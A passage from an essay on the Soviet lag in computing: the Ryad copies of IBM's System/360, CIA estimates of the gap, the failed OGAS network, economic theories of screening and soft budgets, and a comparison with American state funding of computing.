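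In most System/360 models, the processor carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, called microcode, held in a special memory. IBM had written its microcode for its own circuits, and Soviet circuits ran at different speeds. The CIA found some evidence that the Soviets tried to use IBM's microcode directly in their ES-1020, which may be why the first machines failed. The Soviets then had to write their own microcode.

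For the circuits, the Soviets tried to copy exactly a successful series of chips from the American company Texas Instruments. They ran into production problems and had to add an extra transistor to reach comparable speeds. The chips in the powerful ES-1050 ran so hot that the designers struggled to cool them. The machine's circuit boards had twelve layers, while American designers typically used no more than four. Some customers' ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, long after they were installed.

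The Soviet Union could not get manufacturing capacity from IBM's manuals either. Soviet workers wired machines by hand and tested them with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, whereas most Western factories had automatic equipment for both jobs. In 1972 the Soviet Union made an estimated 30 to 40 million integrated circuits for all purposes, but 3,000 small Ryad computers would have needed 50 to 60 million.

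The main saving from copying IBM was supposed to be in software, but Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems (the programs that manage a computer's memory, disks and other jobs) as IBM had taken to write them. Many small differences in hardware caused faults, and the work bored the young programmers assigned to it. The commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. Many of IBM's other programs needed more memory or disk space than a Ryad had.

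East Germany copied IBM more faithfully than anyone else. Its engineers took an IBM computer apart, measured the components and spent at least 7,000 person-years developing production prototypes of their ES-1040. The machine ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and an American manufacturer that examined one reportedly found it highly reliable. An exact copy was therefore possible, at least for a country with close contacts in West German industry, but it required a large engineering project.

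Dorodnitsyn estimated in 1967 that developing Ryad would cost 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, compared with about $5 billion for System/360. The comparison is rough because the official rate was a poor guide to real costs. Soviet sources said that 300,000 people across the bloc were involved, at a time when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000.

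### Output and performance against the plan

The government never published a production target for Ryad. In 1971 a deputy chairman of the state planning agency, Mikhail Rakovsky, spoke of 12,000 to 15,000 machines in the five-year plan that ended in 1975. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the bloc made about 1,700, four-fifths of them in the Soviet Union. Annual output rose from 10 in 1971 to 886 in 1975.

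On those figures, the bloc reached between 11% and 14% of the number Rakovsky promised. That may exaggerate the failure. According to the earlier CIA report, he promised "third-generation" computers, meaning any that used integrated circuits, so the separate family of such machines that Soviet factories were starting to make for controlling industrial processes would also count. Even so, the shortfall was very large.

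The machines also fell short of their specifications:

| Model | Nearest IBM model | Speed planned (thousand operations a second) | Speed achieved | Memory planned (kilobytes) | Memory typically installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 360/30 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 360/40 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | 360/50 | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The Ryads all had only a quarter of their planned maximum memory. This did more harm than the loss of speed because it kept users from running the IBM software that had justified the project. Most Ryads also had either disk drives that held only 7.25 megabytes or imported ones that held 30.

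By 1977 the processors usually worked, but customers complained of overheating and constant trouble with the peripherals. Dust got into the disk drives, and temperature changes made their metal parts expand. Soviet computers ran for 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western users thought they needed 16 to 18 to justify the expense, and each Soviet computer needed two and a half to three times as many staff as a Western one. Soviet newspapers also complained, and Davis and Goodman's survey *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) cites a 1973 *Izvestia* article entitled "At one-third of capacity: why computer efficiency is low".

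The ES machines were also expensive. In 1973 the ES-1020 was expected to cost almost twice as much as a Minsk-32 of about the same power. An ES-1030 was several times as powerful but cost three times as much and needed more highly skilled staff. The Minsk-32 could therefore be the sensible choice for a small enterprise.

Ryad improved in 1976, when Soviet factories introduced the ES-1022. It was about five times as fast as the ES-1020, and dissatisfied customers sent their old machines back for conversion. *A Tale of the Mirror World* puts the bloc's output at about 5,000 Ryads in the five years after their public launch in 1973. That was a real advance on the few thousand older computers the country had owned in 1970, but Soviet officials had hoped for 35,000 Ryads by 1980. Few people noticed the change in daily life. Time magazine reported that an ordinary citizen encountered a computer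 perhaps once in six months, and that Aeroflot, the national airline, still had no computer system for domestic bookings.

### Estimates of the lag in years

American estimates of the Soviet lag differ by several years, partly because they measure different things. The 1985 estimates come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) and *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989), a study by a US Marine officer.

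| Source | What it measures | Lag | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1977 | Command of computing as a whole | About 10 years | General judgement |
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers in the mid-1970s | About 7 years | Comparison of Soviet and Western products |
| CIA, 1985 | Mainframes | 7 to 8 years | Dates of first delivery |
| CIA, 1985 | Mainframes, allowing for quantity, quality and value for money | 11 to 12 years | The same dates, plus about four years by judgement |
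| Wellman | The overall gap in 1985 | 10 to 15 years | Range of published estimates |

First delivery is the most definite of these measures. By that measure, the first Ryads came seven or eight years after IBM's System/360, and the second generation, Ryad-2, came seven or eight years after System/370. The copying programme therefore kept the gap about constant through the 1970s, which still required fast progress because the American industry was advancing quickly. If computers double in performance for their price every two years, a machine seven years behind gives about an eleventh of the performance for the same money.

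Comparing dates of first delivery can understate the Soviet lag, because a handful of unreliable machines counts as much as a thousand good ones. For most users, the date that mattered was when they could get a working computer. On that basis, the CIA predicted in 1980 that the Soviet bloc would still be using machines in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of roughly fifteen years.

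The measure can also be unfair to Soviet engineers. A copy always comes after its original, so comparing Ryad with the IBM models it copied shows little about what those engineers could have done with their own designs.

All of these figures have the weaknesses of Cold War intelligence. The analysts who estimated Ryad production relied on published material, émigrés and the impressions of American visitors to factories, and they called their own 1975 figures tenuous. They had underrated the Soviet industry in 1973, when they expected only a few hundred Ryads in 1975 and growing production of the old Minsk-32. Four years later they reported nearly 900 Ryads and said the Minsk-32 had gone out of production.

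Other errors could run in the opposite direction. Many technical specifications came from Soviet brochures, which the CIA thought too optimistic. The 1985 report also describes civilian machines and assumes that military ones were similar, which was hard to check. The estimates are probably more reliable about the number of computers than about the length of the Soviet lag, because even quite large mistakes would not erase a twelve-to-one difference in numbers, but they might account for the difference between a lag of seven years and one of ten.

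### Minicomputers and personal computers

The Soviet Union also copied minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. From the late 1970s, its SM-3 and SM-4 could run unmodified software for the American PDP-11. The CIA put the lag in minicomputers at four to six years, less than for mainframes. Low production was a bigger problem than the lag. In 1979 a Soviet official hoped that his country would be making 1,000 SM machines a year by 1982, but the PDP-11's maker had almost 100,000 installed worldwide by the end of 1981.

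The microprocessor, which puts a computer's whole processor on one chip, greatly widened the gap in numbers. Intel released the 8080 in 1974, and the Soviet version, the K580, appeared three or four years later, a respectable lag for a copy. But Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller. As American chips became more intricate, Soviet factories that had the plans for a chip often lacked the equipment to make it.

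The Agat, a Soviet personal computer modelled on the Apple II, shows the same difficulty. An American eye surgeon visiting Moscow heard that it cost $17,000, about ten times as much as an Apple. A later estimate put its value at $5,000. Wellman reports that the Soviet Union gave up mass production of the Agat because of high costs and poor quality.

In the mid-1980s the chief designers of the Unified System proposed two large programmes, one for a fourth generation of Ryad mainframes and one for personal computers. *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, on a Russian museum's website, records that the Soviet bloc's governments approved the plan for the new mainframes in May 1987. By the end of that year Americans had more than 38 million computers of all kinds in use, while Soviet officials were planning to make tens of thousands a year.

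Wellman concludes that America produced about a thousand times as many computers as the Soviet Union, but he seems to have compared every computer in use in America with a single year of planned Soviet output. Western makers sold millions of computers a year, so a factor of about a hundred is more likely. That gap was still far wider than in 1970, when computers were expensive machines for institutions and America had about eleven for every Soviet one.

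### Where Soviet work stayed strong

Soviet scientists did best in work that needed few or no computers. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan, a young mathematician in Moscow, published a proof about linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under many simultaneous limits. He showed that the time a computer needs to solve such problems need not grow exponentially with their size. His method turned out to be slow in practice, but the proof changed research on linear programming.

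Some designers also kept building original computers for science and defence. In 1979 Mikhail Kartsev described his M-10, which had several processors working in step. Lebedev's old institute developed the Elbrus-1, which borrowed ideas from an American Burroughs machine of 1970 but could in theory combine up to ten processors. Émigrés often said it was for missile defence. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union built five to ten of these a year from 1979. Cray Research, the leading American maker of supercomputers, delivered an average of seven a year, so the Soviet Union was not behind in numbers in this small class.

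Soviet computers were less powerful than American ones. An informant in 1982 knew of only one Elbrus with more than one processor, and the CIA did not count the Elbrus-1 as a supercomputer. The first Cray had arrived in 1976, and the CIA's analysts expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985. Some Soviet military equipment also used old technology. After a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in 1976 in a MiG-25, one of the fastest fighters in the world, American engineers found vacuum tubes in its electronics.

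Even so, the CIA believed the Soviet Union had enough computers for urgent military and civilian projects that needed only a few, but expected everyone else, including the East European allies, to face shortages and delays. Tens of thousands of factories and offices needed compatible software and a repair service, which a laboratory with a BESM-6 and its own programmers could do without.

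## Explanations for the Soviet lag in computing

Any explanation of the Soviet lag has to account for how it changed over time and where it was largest. The gap was small in the early 1950s, grew to seven or eight years and then held steady through the 1970s. The Soviet Union lagged more in the number and reliability of its computers than in their design, and the gap was narrowest for the few machines that served science and defence.

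### Ideology and the choice of IBM's design

From 1950 until Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and society, as a capitalist pseudo-science. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the campaign in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). Soviet engineers had to write "data" instead of "information", but the armed forces kept developing computers in secret. In 1955 a leading philosophy journal reversed its position, and by 1961 the Communist Party described cybernetics in its programme as crucial to building communism. The lag grew while the leadership was enthusiastic about computers, so ideology was probably not an important cause.

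The decision to copy IBM also came too late to have started the lag. The United States already had far more computers than the Soviet Union before any Ryad computer existed, and the Soviet problem in the 1960s was too many incompatible designs.

Copying may still have kept the gap from closing, since a country that only copies stays behind for as long as copying takes. But weaknesses elsewhere in Soviet industry made the lag much longer. Copying took the Soviet Union seven years, while RCA, an American company, was delivering computers that used most of IBM's instruction set within about two years of IBM's announcement. RCA could draw on an established electronics industry, while the Soviet planners needed new chips, new disk drives and new factories as well as a new computer.

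### Components and Western export controls

Components were one of those weaknesses. Wellman cites Yury Nesterikhin, who directed a Soviet institute of automation, as saying that Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere. Poor components help explain why Ryads overheated and had so little memory. They also explain why the gap in the number of computers widened after the microprocessor arrived, because output then depended on how many good chips a country could make. They do not explain why computers stood idle for lack of programmers. The poor quality of the chips also needs explaining, since Soviet ministries ran the chip factories too.

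Western export controls made this problem worse. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated these controls through a committee called CoCom, which listed goods that members would not sell to communist countries without permission. The lists covered advanced computers and chip-making equipment. In 1977, for example, the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet Union a powerful Cyber 76 computer for weather forecasting, because it might also have military uses.

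Export controls appear to explain only part of the lag. Soviet factories often had the plans for a chip but lacked the machinery to produce it, which the controls restricted. But the Soviet Union also struggled with problems that it could have solved without restricted imports, such as keeping dust out of disk drives and making its Minsk and Ural computers run the same programs. East Germany made a reliable copy of an IBM computer under the same controls, although its contacts in West German industry may have helped it get around them.

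Export controls probably mattered most from the mid-1970s, when progress depended increasingly on specialised chipmaking equipment. Their effect is hard to estimate because they were in force for nearly the whole history of Soviet computing, which leaves no period without them for comparison.

### Military priority

The armed forces had first claim on Soviet computers from the beginning. In January 1950 the government set two teams to work on large machines for military calculations. The Academy of Sciences developed Lebedev's BESM, and a ministry developed a rival called Strela. According to Nautilus, the government declared Strela the winner in 1954 and sent all seven copies to military users.

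The priority given to defence explains why good Soviet machines were concentrated there and why civilian users had to wait. Wellman thinks the Soviet Union could match Western military technology only with an all-out effort on a particular project, which it could not make for every product at once. But military demand does not have to hold back civilian computing, since the American armed forces were also large early buyers of computers.

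The contest between Strela and the BESM also shows that the Soviet state could organise useful competition. The customer in that contest badly wanted fast calculations and could compare the two machines. Offices and factories later had much less influence over what the industry made for them.

### Plan targets and captive customers

Soviet ministries judged a factory mainly by whether it met its production plan, which usually specified a number of units or their total value. A computer shipped with a poor printer and hardly any software still counted toward the target, and the customer had to deal with the problems. Managers who paused production to fix an unreliable printer risked missing the target and losing their bonuses.

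This is consistent with what Ryad's customers received. But the bloc also produced far fewer machines than planners had promised, so the industry was not simply trading quality for quantity.

The makers did get some feedback from users and converted disappointing ES-1020s into better machines, but dissatisfied users could not buy from another supplier. The Minsk-32 was cheaper than the ES-1020 and would have suited many small enterprises better, yet it went out of production within a few years. In a market, some firm might have kept making it for them.

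Some managers also had reasons not to want a computer that worked well. Wellman invents a plastics manufacturer who reports 12% of his raw materials as unusable and has his workers turn them into raincoats to sell on the street. He dreads a computer system that could trace the missing plastic. Gerovitch describes real officials who distorted their figures to make their results look better. Western managers have things to hide too, but a competitor with more accurate accounts can undercut them.

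### Glushkov's national network

The best evidence about rivalry between ministries comes from a computer network that the Soviet Union never built. In January 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, wrote to Khrushchev proposing that the state use computers to manage the economy and gradually link the largest ones. Leonid Brezhnev, who then oversaw science and technology for the party, liked the idea, and a government commission endorsed it.

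Kitov next suggested that the armed forces build an underground network of computer centres for use in war. In peacetime the centres would have little military work, so they could process economic data. Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces refused to combine military and civilian work. Kitov fell from favour for going over his superiors' heads, according to the Danny Reviews review of Benjamin Peters's history of these projects, *How Not to Network a Nation*. Houbolt took a similar risk at NASA in 1961, but NASA's leaders could settle disputes between its centres and eventually adopted his plan.

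Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 and wrote his own letter to Khrushchev. His All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, would collect economic information from across the country and use it to improve the plan. It would have a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and as many as 20,000 local terminals, connected by telephone lines. The party's leaders passed a resolution supporting it.

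In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries. He was badly wrong to judge what the Soviet state could organise by its ambitions.

Over the next eight years the plan went back and forth between government agencies, as *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes in detail. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the state's economic data, was to supervise the network, and the Ministry of Finance did not want a rival to gain so much influence. Some liberal economists also opposed OGAS because they thought it would give the centre too much control.

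On 1 October 1970 the Politburo, the party's highest committee, considered Glushkov's request for money. He had counted on Brezhnev, by then the country's leader, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, who, according to the New East Digital Archive, had promised their backing. Neither attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against the network, and the Politburo refused to fund it as Glushkov had designed it. The party congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local information systems. Glushkov later proposed another national network, which also received too little money and failed.

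During the 1970s each ministry set up its own information system, incompatible with the others, and computers failed to reduce the bureaucracy. Gerovitch reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. That would mean growth of more than 40% a year for well over a decade, so the two counts probably measured different things. In a more believable example he gives, a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

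### Too much central direction or too little

Gerovitch thinks the ministries behaved like separate fiefdoms and used computers to protect their power. Peters gives a similar explanation in *How Not to Network a Nation*, where he contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969. He thinks that ARPANET succeeded because of well-managed public subsidies and cooperation between researchers, and that unregulated competition between Soviet institutions blocked OGAS.

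In *Questions for Ben Peters*, an interview with Gershon, Peters calls the common picture of a centralised, well-regulated Soviet state "empirically wrong". The ministries formed a hierarchy on paper, but in practice officials answered to several authorities with conflicting demands and bargained informally with all of them, an arrangement he calls a heterarchy. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he told Hutchings that this heterarchy, rather than too much hierarchy, made Soviet socialism incompatible with computer networks.

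Gerovitch puts more of the blame on central control. He agrees that the ministries hoarded information, but says that what they did report overloaded the narrow central channels it had to pass through.

Peters's comparison with ARPANET has weaknesses. ARPANET connected research laboratories and did not threaten anyone's control of the American economy, so it faced much less opposition than OGAS did. Times Higher Education's review of his book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes OGAS as complex and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks Western engineers were developing. A harsher review from Furtherfield, an arts organisation, calls his thesis "specious" and criticises him for saying too little about how the projects worked day to day.

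Peters also rejects technological backwardness as an explanation. He may be right about the 1970 decision, because it depended on which agency would control the network. But the country then had few computers, and most were incompatible. Even if Brezhnev and Kosygin had come to the meeting and approved the plan, Glushkov would still have had to build the network with unreliable equipment and get data from ministries that did not want to share it.

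The failure of OGAS also concerns how the Soviet Union used computers more than how it made them, so it can't explain why a Ryad overheated. But computer production had a similar coordination problem. In 1986, seventeen years after the Soviet Union chose IBM's design, the government created a state committee for computing. Its chairman told *Pravda* that its chief task was to unify the efforts of the ministries.

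The conclusion that central direction failed is therefore too simple. For most of its history, Soviet computing was not a concentrated project, because no single authority controlled the money, people and decisions. It was not decentralised competition either, because the ministries could not lose their customers to one another. Ryad, which had one standard for six countries, came closest to a concentrated project. It kept the lag from growing but did not reduce it.

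A critic of planning could reply that centralisation itself created the fiefdoms. No office in Moscow could understand every industry, so the leadership had to delegate to ministries. Each ministry then had a monopoly and controlled the information its superiors needed to supervise it. Beria's committee could overrule the ministries because the bomb had priority over everything else, and a state cannot give every industry that priority. This is a good argument against running a whole economy from the centre but a weaker one against a single project with one goal, though a large enough project could develop fiefdoms of its own.

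### Two screeners or two funders

Rivalry between officials can affect which ideas survive in an organisation. The number of approvals a project needs also matters, even if everyone involved is honest and wants the best result. Sah and Stiglitz model this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, final version 1986) by assuming that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones.

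In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two screeners in turn. In a polyarchy, two screeners decide independently, and a project that one rejects can go to the other. If each screener approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*², and the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

Suppose each screener approves good projects with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability 0.3. The hierarchy then accepts 36% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, while the polyarchy's two independent funders accept 84% of good projects and 51% of bad ones. The hierarchy therefore avoids more failures but misses more successes.

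Which is better depends on how common good projects are and how much they are worth. The table gives the total result for 100 projects when each bad project loses 1 unit.

| Good projects out of 100 | Gain from each good project | Hierarchy | Two independent funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 1 | −4.5 | −37.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.9 | −3.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 63.9 | 122.1 |

When only one project in ten is good, the independent funders do better if a success gains at least about eight times what a failure loses. Early computing probably met that condition, since experiments cost little compared with the value of a working design. A Moon landing is different because a bad choice can use up most of the budget or kill the crew.

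If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, two funders do better than one when a screener is more likely to reject a good project (0.4 here) than to accept a bad one (0.3).

These results assume that screeners apply the same standards in both systems. Sah and Stiglitz also consider screeners who choose their own standards. Independent funders then become stricter, because nobody will check their decisions and they know that some of the proposals they receive are the other funder's rejects. In one example with equal gains and losses, this makes the polyarchy better when fewer than half of the projects are good, which reverses the result for fixed standards.

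The Soviet factory manager with his flat iron had to get through a far longer hierarchy. If 60 officials each had a 99% chance of signing and decided independently, he would get every signature only about 55% of the time. Real officials influence one another, and a manager can try again, but a long chain of approvals can stop good projects even when nobody is hostile to them.

The model concerns who can approve a project, not who owns the organisation. As with Nelson's calculation for parallel projects, a single authority could copy the polyarchy by giving two deputies separate budgets and letting either approve a project. The Soviet rocket programme worked a little like this, because designers could look for different political patrons, but its projects were also hard to stop once they had started.

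### Projects that nobody stops

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes how a sensible funder can end up rescuing bad projects even when officials are neither weak nor corrupt.

Suppose that research on a new machine costs 10, development costs 40, and the finished machine is worth 70 on average. A good project then earns 20. A bad project needs another 40 to finish, so it costs 90 in total and loses 20. A funder who knew at the start that the project was bad would not begin it. But a funder who finds out only after spending 50 will pay the extra 40, because finishing brings in 70 and limits the loss to 20, while stopping would lose the full 50.

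The people working on the project find out sooner, after the research stage, that it is bad. If they expected no rescue, they would stop then, with only 10 spent. Because they expect the funder to pay and they benefit from finishing, they keep quiet and carry on. The funder would do better by promising never to rescue anyone, but nobody would believe the promise. A government that also wants to protect jobs has even more reason to break it.

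In a market, rescuing a project may need money from several investors, who know different things about it and may not agree on terms. A new investor also has to receive part of the return, which gives the original one less reason to supervise the work carefully. These difficulties give developers reason to believe that a bad project will run out of money, so they abandon it earlier.

Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that Soviet planners had to screen projects more carefully beforehand, with committees and expert reviews, because they couldn't stop bad ones later. Such reviews take time and reject some promising ideas, and planners may also run fewer projects in parallel. The damage is greatest when little is known in advance and the research stage is cheap. Under those conditions, a market could start many projects and drop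 most of them.

Qian and Xu say that their theory explains why centralised economies did so badly in computing but not in the nuclear or aerospace industries. Maskin and Xu add that the physics of aerospace was well understood from the start, whereas computer science was still at an early stage when work on Soviet computers began.

### Trying the theory on the cases

The Soviet bomb fits the theory well. Before building it, Kurchatov and Khariton knew from Fuchs and the American tests that their design would work, so screening in advance was easy.

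The Soviet Moon programme only partly fits this explanation. The N1 kept its funding through four failed launches, as one would expect with a soft budget constraint. But the government had approved too many competing rockets and spacecraft rather than too few, and the programme failed despite a good understanding of the physics. "Aerospace" also covers missiles and satellites, in which the Soviet Union did much better, so the general claim may be true even though the Moon programme is a poor example.

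Computing is also an awkward case for the theory. The Soviet Union was closest to the West in the early 1950s, when the science was youngest and two Soviet teams were working in parallel. In the 1960s it had several families of computers. The theory explains the decision to copy IBM more convincingly, since planners could defend IBM's design as already proven. But copying removed most of the uncertainty about the design, and the Ryad programme still ran into serious trouble. Qian and Xu's screening problem may explain why the planners did not back something more original, but it does not explain why they had so much difficulty building the computers they chose.

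The Manhattan Project lies outside the theory's comparison of whole economies, but it shows that a single funder can sometimes stop its own projects. Groves's organisation dropped the centrifuge and then the plutonium gun. It had a war to win, and continuing a failing method would have taken people and money from better uses. It also neglected thermal diffusion at first, which is the kind of mistake Qian and Xu expect from screening in advance.

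Market economies also have soft budget constraints, such as the US government's rescue of savings and loan institutions, which Maskin and Xu mention. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) argues that large companies often share uncertain research with small independent firms because they find it hard to stop their own bad projects. The paper finds that drug companies with more research alliances also invent more new kinds of drug. The alliances may not be the cause, because better companies may attract more partners.

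Guo and colleagues also cite Kornai's count of 87 revolutionary innovations made during the Soviet Union's lifetime, 86 of which came from capitalist economies. The count depends on which inventions Kornai considered revolutionary, and capitalist countries were richer and had more researchers in total. But those differences are unlikely to explain a ratio of 86 to one.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

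Soviet designers produced impressive machines in small numbers, so a shortage of talented designers was probably not the main problem. Mass production, software and maintenance were much weaker. These depended on many factories and ministries working together, whereas a laboratory could build and maintain a single machine largely by itself.

The effects of plan targets, captive customers and soft budgets are much harder to separate, because the same ministry often set a factory's targets, decided who would receive its products and rescued it when it failed. No part of the Soviet computer industry had only one of these problems, so nobody can measure how much damage each did. East Germany had all three and still made its reliable copy, so these problems did not make poor quality inevitable.

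The effect of central direction is hard to separate from these other factors. To isolate it, one would have to study governments that directed computing programmes in countries where firms could still go bankrupt and customers could switch suppliers.

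## American computing and state programmes in market economies

American computer makers could go bankrupt and their customers could switch suppliers, but for the industry's first fifteen years the federal government was both its main customer and its main source of research money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history that draws partly on Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer*, estimates that the government provided about three-quarters of funding for computing before 1960. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35% as late as 1963.

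Both superpowers therefore used public money to start their computer industries. They differed in how many public bodies could spend it and in what suppliers could do with the results.

### Separate agencies and the SAGE air-defence system

Nobody was in charge of American computing as a whole. The Navy, the Air Force, the Census Bureau, the Atomic Energy Commission and others each ordered machines for their own work. In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore commissioned a supercomputer from Remington Rand, and a year later IBM began one for Los Alamos, the other weapons laboratory. The National Bureau of Standards bought the first Univac computers for other agencies, but they took so long to arrive that it built its own machine, which was running in 1950.

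Whirlwind, one of the most influential early computers, survived because it had more than one potential funder. It began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. Jay Forrester, its designer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned it into a general-purpose computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 his estimate was almost $3 million. In 1951 the Defense Department was trying to centralise its computer research, and the Navy planned to cut Whirlwind's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, persuaded the Air Force to pay instead. The Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on Whirlwind, nearly four times as much as the Navy.

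The Air Force wanted the computer for SAGE, a network of 23 centres that would combine radar reports and direct the defence against Soviet bombers. SAGE was itself a concentrated project, with the Air Force as its only customer and an MIT laboratory in charge. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned more than $500 million. The whole system cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. By the time the last centres opened in 1963, the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

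SAGE was therefore poor value as a defence, but other companies could use what its engineers had learned. MIT licensed Whirlwind's magnetic-core memory to at least eight computer makers, and it remained the standard memory until the early 1970s. The non-profit company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963. It made no effort to stop other employers from hiring them, and about 6,000 left for other organisations. IBM used its experience from SAGE to build SABRE, an airline reservation system of a kind Aeroflot lacked for domestic flights.

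### Early purchases of integrated circuits

In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits from Fairchild, and the Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile. The chips were expensive, but they saved weight and power. Anna Slomovic, a policy analyst quoted in FedTech (2018), credits these two decisions with moving integrated circuits into large-scale production.

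History of Computer Communications reproduces figures that Richard Nelson, the economist who studied parallel projects, published for the early market. Subtracting federal purchases from his totals gives the amount that private buyers spent:

| Year | Federal purchases ($ million) | Private purchases ($ million) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
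| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The US government was the only buyer of integrated circuits in 1962. By 1968 it was buying almost thirty times as much, but private spending had also grown, from about $6 million in 1964 to $197 million.

Popular histories overstate Apollo's role in the early chip market. FedTech (2019) repeats a claim that the programme bought at least a million chips, or about 60% of American output between 1962 and 1967. If a million chips had been 60% of output, the industry's $516 million in sales would have come from about 1.7 million chips, at roughly $300 each. The Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that Apollo bought 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, which comes to about 1% of the market by value. The government as a whole bought 56% in those years, so the 60% figure probably describes all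 federal purchases. By 1965, Minuteman II had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user.

The orders also went to several companies. Texas Instruments, Westinghouse and Clevite made circuits for Minuteman, and Apollo's demand encouraged Philco to enter the business. According to JEDEC, an electronics standards body, the industry's trade association already had 54 semiconductor makers as members in 1961, up from 39 the year before.

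### ARPA and researchers' choice of funders

The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Four years later ARPA opened an office for computing under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who wanted people to work with computers directly instead of leaving programs to run overnight. The office spent $15 million in 1965, far more than any other agency gave to computing research. Most of the money went to large groups at a few universities, such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

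Its largest early grant supported Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 to develop time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, had paid for an earlier, smaller system there. IBM did not want to modify its machines for Project MAC, so MIT hired General Electric instead. By 1967 twenty companies were competing to sell time on shared computers, and IBM had to follow them into time-sharing.

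An ARPA manager needed approval from only two people to pursue a promising idea, the head of the office and the head of the agency, whereas the Soviet factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make a flat iron. ARPA was also not the only funder, so a project it refused could still go ahead. In the 1970s, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at Berkeley wanted to build a relational database, which stores information in tables that users can search by describing what they want. ARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned them down because the Defense Department was already paying for other database research. The NSF and two other military offices funded the work, and relational databases later became one of the main ways of storing information.

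Sah and Stiglitz's model gives a rough idea of how much a choice of funders can help. With the same approval rates as before, an agency that requires two approvals funds 36% of good proposals and 9% of bad ones. If researchers can apply to five such agencies that decide independently, 89% of good proposals get funded, but so do 38% of bad ones. American officials talked to one another, so their decisions were not fully independent. Critics in the 1950s complained about duplication and waste, as one would expect from the model's figure for bad proposals.

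### Buying from suppliers and assigning the work

A government that buys from competing suppliers specifies what it needs and lets them decide how to make it. The suppliers keep most of what they learn and can sell improved versions to other customers. If one delivers bad chips, the government can order from another. A ministry that assigns the work chooses the factory, sets its target and tells customers where their machines will come from. It can put pressure on the factory's managers if the chips are bad, but it has no other supplier.

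An agency that funds research can pay several groups to develop their own ideas and let them publish the results, or it can put one programme in charge of a subject and keep others out.

The American government also made such assignments. In 1980 the Defense Department began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to move commercial chip technology into military equipment. John Alic writes in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that the Secretary of Defense's office gave the programme a near-monopoly on military research into silicon chips. It spent more than $900 million over the decade, but few of its new chips reached military systems, mainly because military procurement was so slow. This happened without central planning of the whole economy. The programme's poor results did little damage to the rest of the chip industry, however, because it had plenty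 of other customers by then.

### System/360 as a concentrated private project

IBM had about two-thirds of the American computer market in 1961, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. It sold several families of computers that could not run one another's programs, and its managers decided to replace them all with System/360, the design that the Soviet bloc later copied. IBM's managers therefore controlled the money, the engineers and the choice of architecture for most of the American industry.

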